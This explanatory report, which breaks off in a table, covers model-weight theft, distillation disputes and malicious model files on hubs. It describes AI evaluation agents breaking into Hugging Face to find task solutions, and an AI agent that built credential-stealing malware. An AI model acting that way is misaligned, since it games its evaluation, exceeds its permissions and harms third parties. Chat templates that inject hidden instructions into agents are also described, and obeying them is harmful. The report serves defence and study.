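A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. Developers already quantize models to make them cheaper to run, but those models have to work well while compressed. A thief can compress the weights further, because they can be restored to full size after the transfer and some of the damage repaired with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how much further, using two small open-weight models and MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

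| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (uncompressed) | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (uncompressed) | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 |

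The 1.5B model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, though fourteenfold is closer. The 7B model lost 22 points, almost half its margin over guessing, at 1.52 bits. The comparison is unfair because the 1.5B model received a billion tokens of repair training and the 7B model only 50 million. More training might have closed the gap, but the experiments do not show that it would.

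The results for the 7B model also weaken the claim that thieves can compress far more than providers do. At about 3 bits and 2.3 bits per weight, an existing compression method for deployed models scored 65.6 and 60.3, about the same as the new one. The new method was clearly better only at the smallest size, where it scored 48.5 against 34.0, but at that size the model had lost much of its ability.

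Brown and colleagues nevertheless give a compression range of 16 to 100 times. The upper end relies on Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals even at very small sizes. The researchers lacked the resources to run full evaluations on that model, so nobody knows how well the compressed version would answer questions. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would make leading models more exposed to theft than the two in the table.

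The researchers tested how compression would affect a theft by imagining a model the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. Their attacker controls up to 200,000 customer accounts and can use at most a tenth of the data the service sends to them. The times below are based on these figures, for the full weights and for weights compressed to 1/32 of that size.

| What an average customer receives each day | Full weights | 32 times smaller |
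|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects the speed of the theft more than compression does. Adding one image a day makes the theft 51 times faster, compared with 32 times for compression. The factor of 32 is optimistic for the thief, because in the nearest MMLU result, the 1.5B model at 0.58 bits per weight had lost eight points.

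The researchers also estimated the attacker's chance of finishing before being caught. It is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days. At 0.1% a day, a 188-day theft succeeds 83% of the time and a 6,000-day theft 0.2% of the time. But the 0.1% is the researchers' guess, and at 1% a day the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a more active thief is likely easier to notice.

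Compression would undo part of the protection that Rinberg and colleagues propose. If a 1 TB model could be shrunk by a factor of 14 without serious damage, stealing it would take about two weeks instead of 200 days. Without the check, the same theft would take less than two hours. If the terabyte consisted of weights that the provider had already quantized to 4 bits, compressing them to 1.15 bits would shrink them by a factor of only 3.5, and the theft would still take 57 days.

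### Limiting outgoing traffic and tracing stolen copies

A provider can also cap the total amount of data that leaves its servers. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits at SL4, although its experts argued heatedly about them. Some considered such limits incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

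Brown and colleagues assume about 100 million daily users. If each receives ten pages of text, the service sends out 3 TB a day, so a cap on outgoing data set exactly at customers' needs would still let an attacker take the whole 3.6 TB model in little more than a day. A cap therefore works best when the operator also inspects what the traffic contains. For services that also produce images or speech, the researchers suggest separating the language model from the machines that assemble the final output, so that the cap around the weights can stay close to the volume of text.

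An organisation with a small model and few users can set a much tighter cap. Suppose the hospital runs Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, or 13.5 GB, and its doctors request 1,000 one-page summaries a day. At about 3 kilobytes a page, the server needs to send only 3 megabytes a day, and stealing the weights at that rate would take more than 12 years. With no cap, a connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer them in 18 minutes. But if the hospital fine-tuned the model by training an adapter, a thief would need only the adapter, which is a much smaller file.

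Brown and colleagues tested three further defences that change the weights. One, extra training to make a model harder to compress, increased the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. Another regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. They showed that an attacker could undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little computing, though recovering a whole model appeared much harder.

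The researchers consider forensic watermarks the most promising of the three. The owner hides a short code in the weights that records when and where the copy was in use. If the model later turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the code to identify the server it came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a data-centre graphics card. The researchers could still read it without error after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

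That test was mild compared with the repair training in the same paper's compression experiments, which used 50 million to a billion tokens, and it did not include a deliberate attempt to remove the mark. A watermark also does not prevent theft. It would be most useful against leaks like those of LLaMA and Mistral, because a developer could give each recipient a differently marked copy and find out whose copy had leaked.

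### Copies on customers' premises and devices

The calculations above assume that the thief can take the weights only over the network. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude a person on site who could copy the weights to a USB drive. A customer that runs a developer's model in its own building has employees who could do this.

RAND lists on-premises deployment as one of five environments where a developer has to protect its weights, along with training, research, internal use and public interfaces. Many of the measures in RAND's framework depend on control over the building and the staff. At SL3, for example, security teams sweep the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices, and only a small number of people may work with the weights. A developer can write these requirements into a contract but cannot easily check whether the customer follows them. Hardware that keeps the weights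 encrypted in memory could make the developer less dependent on the customer's staff. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this hardware as the next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

Copies on phones and laptops are even harder to protect. SL2 requires weights to be kept only on servers, so a developer cannot meet even that level for a model it ships inside an app. The device's owner has the file and can study it for as long as they like. Models that fit on a phone are also small enough to copy quickly.

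A hospital that keeps its fine-tuned model on its own machines faces the same problem with its staff. Even at 16 bits, Qwen3.8-27B fits on a cheap USB stick. A few basic SL1 and SL2 measures can protect the weights better than the size of the file does: keeping all copies on a small number of monitored servers, giving few administrators access, and logging every read.

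## Can a hosted model be copied through its interface?

A customer of a hosted service cannot access the weight files, but every answer reveals a little about the model. Someone who collects enough answers can try to calculate some of the weights, or can use the answers to train a new model that behaves like the original. Researchers call both "model stealing". Calculation has recovered only a small part of any commercial language model's weights. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, works well, and AI companies do it routinely.

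### Calculating weights from answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) traces research on copying models through their interfaces to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Researchers later copied small neural networks almost exactly by making tiny changes to an input and measuring how the output changed. Those methods fail on language models because the input is words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, and because the models are far larger and contain components the methods can't handle.

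Carlini and colleagues worked backwards from the output instead. The last layer of a language model takes a list of h numbers, the model's internal summary of the text so far, and turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × internal summary

W, the last layer, is a table of weights with one row per token and h columns, where h is the width of the model. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so once a researcher has complete scores for h different prompts, every further set of scores is a combination of the earlier ones. The researcher can find h by counting how many sets it takes to reach that point. The researcher can also recover W from the same scores, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

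OpenAI gave the researchers permission to try extracting part of five of its models through the API. They recovered the last layer of two old models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 in API fees. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they measured only the width, for $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not do it, to keep the weights secure.

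The last layer is a small part of a model. LLaMA 7B, one of the open models in the same tests, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its last layer holds 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. In LLaMA 65B the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, a theoretical paper from later in 2024, likewise lists only isolated components that researchers had extracted from large language models.

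The attack relied on two API options. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. The changes also hurt some honest developers, who had used the second option to keep a model's output within fixed limits.

### Training an imitation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answers more probable. In the simplest version it reduces this quantity:

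loss = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ)

Each q is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the teacher's answer. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer parameters, and its weights will not match the teacher's. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between matching a model's performance on some kind of task, which is the aim of distillation, and matching its output on every possible input.

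Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells distillation as a cloud service. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, most distillation is fairly benign and uses a model to clean up and refine existing data. Anthropic and Google object to others distilling their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

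Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is especially valuable for training a student model because it shows how to reach an answer, so providers hide it or show only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Anthropic's measurements of the difference this makes. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on summarised reasoning scored 8.6 points lower, at 71.8%. The article does not give the student's score before training, so the total gain from training on Claude's output cannot be calculated from these figures.

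The benefits of distillation also vary widely by task, according to Interconnects. A lab without its own training process for a skill can improve massively by distilling it, while other skills gain less. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that distilled models may appear comparable to the originals only on select benchmarks.

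Safeguards that run as separate programs, such as filters, stay with the provider when a model is copied. A student model could learn to refuse harmful requests from examples of refusals, but a developer who collects answers about programming will have few such examples. Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it stated without qualification that they do not transfer. It also said that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The September report gives no figures for either claim, such as how often a distilled model refuses harmful requests. The claim about safeguards is plausible, because the tampering experiments by Hossain and colleagues show that even harmless training data can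 leave a model with weak refusals.

The developer of a distilled model can add its own safety training. Anthropic accuses Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3, which Z.AI had put through its own safety evaluations. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argues that distilled models have in practice been released without safeguards proportionate to their abilities. Someone other than the two companies would have to test the released models to settle the disagreement.

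### The disclosures of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Google inferred from the range of questions that the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The report does not name the sender, but attributes such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. Google saw no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

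On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than 1%. Anthropic based the attributions on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other companies. Anthropic's post describes this evidence but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. In the same month, OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

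The White House memo of 23 April refers to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. Kratsios asserted that the government had information about them but named no company. The rest of the memo is mainly commitments to share information, help companies coordinate, develop good practice and consider ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considered these steps reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese labs.

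In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven labs and gives counts for five of them. The counts cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
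| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These totals are not counts of training examples. Z.AI used most of the 3 million exchanges from one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected, and some of Moonshot's exchanges were its own customers' requests, forwarded to Claude. Anthropic also found that some accounts Alibaba used carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to tell which company sent which requests.

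On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For several of the companies, it lists the models they copied and the skills they wanted. The agencies also conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. For the first conclusion, they point to the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the companies valued distillation, but not how much of their progress came from it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the second conclusion is about whether the government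 knew about the distillation, not whether it directed it.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the period they give is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, although it is an open-weight model.

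The advisory also asserts that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had made a similar accusation in July (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected at the time that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report does little to support the advisory's claim. According to the report, only one distillation case involved Fable, and Z.AI abandoned the only attempt on Fable that the report describes. The agencies may have other information that they have not published.

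### The dispute over theft

The accusations cover acts that differ in legal standing. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards, which Anthropic alleges happened, is fraud regardless of how the accounts are used. Breaking a provider's terms of service is a breach of contract. The dispute is about training on a model's answers. Google calls distillation of its models a form of intellectual property theft, but the owner still has its weights, and the service sells the answers. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called this a "somewhat loaded position". The accusers also trained their own models on other people's work, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of a copyrighted novel from both Claude and Gemini.

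DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing had made its own accusation in July, covered in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

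Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and its February post used the findings to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Tian Feng, quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), called this an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. 许 reports that Anthropic also gave up revenue for its position by turning away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, though a company might accept that loss to protect a lead over its rivals.

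How much distillation has helped the Chinese labs is still unknown. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for sanctions against them but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab. An earlier Just Security article cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how these labs come close to American models with much less computing power.

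### Countermeasures and their costs

Providers can check who their customers are. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from a country it does not serve, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders do not provide it. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, so honest applicants in those groups must prove more about themselves.

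Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that try to recognise and block distillation. They wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, or fewer than 1,000 in a million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifiers block, including harmless ones. It also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

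Hiding the reasoning creates extra work and expense for developers. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, developers using API accounts created since 31 August 2026 cannot change an earlier part of a conversation and still keep the reasoning that followed it. The rule also covers older accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Software that shortens long conversations or changes the model's tools partway through may need rewriting. Developers can let the API discard the reasoning instead, but the model may then produce many more tokens, adding to their bill.

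Anthropic's own early measurements suggest that its countermeasures together reduced the reasoning that distillers extract by 90% to 99%, but the company can count only the extraction it detects. The countermeasures may also just send distillers to other models. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up on Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

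The agencies' advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and Google reports having defences that can make a student model worse. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. For a hospital, that could mean a wrong detail in a discharge summary, which is more dangerous than an open refusal.

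When Fable 5 flagged a request as distillation, Anthropic sent it to a weaker model and told the user, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that Anthropic initially hid a separate set of limits on using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It had since made them visible, according to an update to that post on 11 June 2026.

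A provider could hide a statistical watermark in its model's text and look for traces of it in a rival's model. This would interfere less with honest use, and any traces might give outsiders evidence they could check. Anthropic's September account of its defences does not mention watermarking.

A copying campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them, so companies can compare what they see. Just Security reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limits how much they share. Sharing what customers type would also reduce those customers' privacy. Carlini and colleagues warned that pooling queries to catch one person behind many accounts could create significant privacy risks.

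The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* identifies it as H.R. 8283. The bill, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026, would require the government to identify and publicly list companies that extract American models, and would allow the president to freeze their assets. Just Security notes that cloud companies worry about the cost of screening customers, and that asset freezes would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. A US hospital that runs Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B might face the same questions, since the agencies named Alibaba in September.

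## What can a downloaded model file do to the computer that loads it?

An organisation that runs its own model usually downloads it from a model hub as a repository, a folder that holds the weights, settings, documentation and sometimes program code. Some model formats, and some of the files that accompany the weights, can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the model. If a hospital loaded such a model, those instructions could steal passwords from its server or copy the patients' notes stored there. The model might still write good summaries, so the staff would have no reason to suspect it.

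### Code in and around the weights

Many older models use pickle, a Python format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other code. The computer follows them while it opens the file, before anyone has typed a prompt. In May, The Next Web (2026) described pickle files that gave an attacker direct access to the machine of anyone who loaded them. Others stole credentials (the passwords and keys that let a person or program log in) or downloaded more malicious software.

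PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, has blocked code embedded in model files by default since version 2.6, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a security news article. An organisation that uses an older version, or has turned the restriction off to load an old model, is still exposed.

A repository can also include Python code beside the weights. Developers often include it because a model with a new architecture may need code that the standard libraries do not have yet. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such code only if the user turns on a setting to trust it. The code can then do whatever the user's own programs can do.

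A less well-known risk is the chat template, a short program that assembles a conversation into the exact text the model reads, for example by marking which words came from the user. The serving software runs it before every reply. A malicious template can add sentences to every prompt, and the user does not see them because the chat window displays only the conversation.

Common programs for running models on a personal computer restrict what a template can do, so it cannot take over the machine directly. Some serving programs lack this restriction. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes malicious templates that broke no restriction. When a certain phrase appeared, one template gave any AI agent (a model that can operate a computer) a false instruction to download and run a program. Another instructed the model to begin every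 answer with a command, so that the user might copy and run it.

Researchers had tried this in the laboratory before it appeared on a hub. According to Düzgün, Pillar Security demonstrated it in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues tested it on 18 models and four serving programs in 2026.

### What the safetensors format changes

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of weights), and the numbers follow. The format has no place for instructions, so a program that reads the file correctly does not run any code from it.

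The safetensors format also makes it harder to hide data in a model file. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly. GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models on one's own computer, has no such rule. Software that loads a GGUF file reads the parts that the header points to and ignores the rest, so an attacker can store an entire program there. The program cannot start by itself, but it can be started if, for example, a person runs a command that the model has printed.

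Many legitimate models are distributed as GGUF files, including Unsloth's quantized copy of Qwen3.8-27B. The hospital has reason to check what a GGUF file contains, but not to avoid the format.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. The repository can also contain Python code, and its chat template is normally in a separate file. Safetensors also doesn't remove harmful behaviour that the weights have learned. An attacker may not need weights at all. ThreatRoundup reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a malicious repository on Hugging Face that contained none.

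### How many malicious models there are

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security blog Malspark. The scan found five malicious models, about one in 655,000, from two publishers. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total and were all still online.

One publisher uploaded two models advertised as uncensored, each containing a hidden program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. On 26 November the publisher rewrote both chat templates so that the models' output would include a request to run a command that starts the program. Anyone who checked only the templates before that day would probably have found nothing wrong.

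The number of malicious models is likely higher than five. All five were GGUF files, and the detection tool that Düzgün released with the results works on that format. The count is therefore little help in estimating how often pickle files, or Python code distributed with the weights, are malicious. A scan on a single day also misses any repository that Hugging Face has already taken down.

Two days before the scan, for example, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from a single account. According to JFrog's 24 November report, as summarised by ThreatRoundup, two of them posed as language models and contained code that steals credentials from servers that run models. Nine were test uploads, and the other two were for storing stolen data. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested them, but could not identify the person directing it. Fourteen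 seconds after the first upload, the agent triggered the code in its own test run, exposing its keys and a database password. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The malicious repository with the year's largest download figure imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine model. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) that it received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. That put it at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. Its publisher had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that collected saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

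HiddenLayer considers the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatically generated names. The download rate, nearly four a second, is also suspicious because it is roughly three times the rate that Casper and colleagues gave for gpt-oss-120b, one of the best-known open-weight models. A high count helps an attacker because people treat popularity as a sign of quality.

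Even an accurate download count is a poor measure of harm. Düzgün mentions more than 2,400 victims in the headline but explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times, and automated systems fetch models that nobody opens. People who open a malicious model may also escape harm. The imitation of Privacy Filter affected only those who ran its script on Windows, and the two uncensored models Düzgün describes could cause harm only if a user ran the printed command. Neither report gives the number of infected computers.

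Based on these figures, the risk appears small for an organisation that downloads a well-known model from its developer's own page. It is probably higher for someone who searches for uncensored versions or clicks on whatever is trending, because the attackers in these cases used such models as bait. A single mistake can also be serious. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to treat the whole computer as compromised and wipe it before logging in to anything.

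### Borrowed and abandoned names

The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter relied on a name resembling OpenAI's. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly identical malicious code under a connected account. The repositories' names referred to DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular model families. People who fine-tune or quantize a model normally keep its name in their version's title, so readers can't tell from a familiar model name who made the file.

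An attacker can sometimes obtain a model's original name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name, followed by the model's name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name. A program that still refers to the old address will then download whatever the new owner has put there.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that the model catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing its own code and deployed them through the catalogues. The code ran on the cloud machines that served the models. Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily for models whose publishers had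 disappeared. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could have taken over.

A customer who selects a model from a cloud catalogue may never visit Hugging Face and may assume that the cloud company has checked the file. In the cases that Unit 42 tested, the catalogue passed on whatever file was at the model's old Hugging Face address. A company that sells access to open-weight models has the same problem if it downloads them from a hub. If a hospital used that company's service, malicious code could run on the machine that handles the hospital's notes, even though the code would not be on the hospital's own computers.

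### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A user who checks the publisher's name still depends on the hub to deliver the file that the publisher uploaded. That dependence was seriously tested in July 2026, when AI agents from an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for solutions to the evaluation's tasks. Hugging Face published a first statement on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

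The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off two days later. They got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software run code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The hub's users face a similar attack, in which a file that should contain only data acts as a program.

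According to Hugging Face's damage summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the evaluation. The agents also read technical records of searches on the dataset server. An earlier version of the timeline stated more firmly that the datasets contained solutions, but Hugging Face corrected this on 30 July.

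The agents got much further into the company's internal systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) lists an internal database, service credentials, production clusters (groups of connected servers) and a small number of source-code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one record that held 136 keys.

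They also obtained permission to change source code. This was more dangerous for the hub's users than the reading, because someone who can alter a hub's software might be able to alter what it distributes. Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised changes. It also checked the digests of its published software, and all of them matched the expected values, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the Italian technology company noze. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.

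Hugging Face first said it had found no evidence of tampering with any public models. The later summary said more firmly that the intrusion had not affected customers' public models. No published evidence contradicts this, but it is the company's own finding. Although outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face, noze pointed out in July that nobody independent had confirmed the account.

HiddenLayer later found internal production settings and credentials from the intrusion in public repositories. Hugging Face had already revoked the affected credentials by then, and it advised all its users to replace their own access keys as a precaution.

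The investigation also gave Hugging Face an unexpected reason to run a model on its own machines. The records of the attack were too long for people to read in time, so it first tried to analyse them with leading language models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

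Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own infrastructure. The model helped decode material that the agents had disguised, which mattered because a simple search of the records had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Self-hosting also kept the attack data and the credentials in it inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but says it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

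Hugging Face ran the chip company NVIDIA's quantized copy of the model rather than Z.AI's original file, so it had to trust a third party's conversion even while investigating its own hub.

### Scanning, pinned versions and signatures

Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and has brought in the security companies JFrog and Wiz to improve the scanning. A clean result means that the scanner did not recognise anything dangerous. The Next Web reports that some malicious pickle files escaped the hub's scanner because of how their makers had packed them. JFrog's repository without weights drew no warning from Hugging Face. The publisher of the GGUF files that Düzgün examined had compressed one hidden program so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and had put filler after the other to defeat tools that read only the end of a file.

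False alarms are also a problem because malicious models are so rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one harmless repository in a thousand would raise about 3,300 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories. Even if it also caught all five of Düzgün's models, more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong. A hub therefore has to set its scanner to flag fewer models or pay people to review the warnings. An organisation that scans only the few models it wants to use can run a much stricter scanner.

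Pinning a version means telling the software to fetch one exact version of a repository instead of the latest. Hugging Face gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents. ThreatRoundup recommends pinning, along with reading any Python code before allowing it to run. If the hospital pins a version that its staff have examined, the publisher cannot change the template without the hospital's knowledge. Pinning also protects against abandoned names, because a new owner cannot produce different files with the old identifier. However, the pinned version may itself be unsafe. A hospital that had pinned one of the uncensored models before 26 November would have avoided the rewritten template, but its file would still have contained the hidden program.

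Model signing adds proof of who issued the file. The publisher holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. The two steps are:

digest = hash(model files)

signature = sign(digest, private key)

The hospital calculates the digest of its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If anyone has changed the files since the publisher signed them, the check fails. The Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to do the same within their own organisations, by signing each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) and verifying it before using it in the next stage. Verification would then fail if an employee had secretly altered a checkpoint between stages, unless that employee could also sign it.

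Tools for signing models are fairly new. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, and NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue at about the same time. It is unclear how widely other publishers had followed by late 2026. Until signing is common, an organisation cannot reject every unsigned model without losing too many good ones.

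Quantizing a model changes the file, so a signature from Alibaba on Qwen3.8-27B would not match Unsloth's 4-bit copy. Unsloth could sign its own copy, but that signature would show only where the file came from, not whether Unsloth converted the model faithfully.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer is honest or competent. A criminal can sign a malicious model with their own key. A respected developer may sign a model without knowing that somebody tampered with its training data, and an intruder who takes over the signing system can issue files that pass every check. The July intrusion shows that this last possibility is realistic. The agents had permission to change source code at Hugging Face, a major hub, though they are not known to have used it to alter anything the company released.

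The table compares pinning and signing against the main ways in which a harmful file could reach the hospital.

| What happens | Does pinning a version help? | Does checking a signature help? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher adds something harmful after the hospital's review | Yes | No, the publisher can sign the new version |
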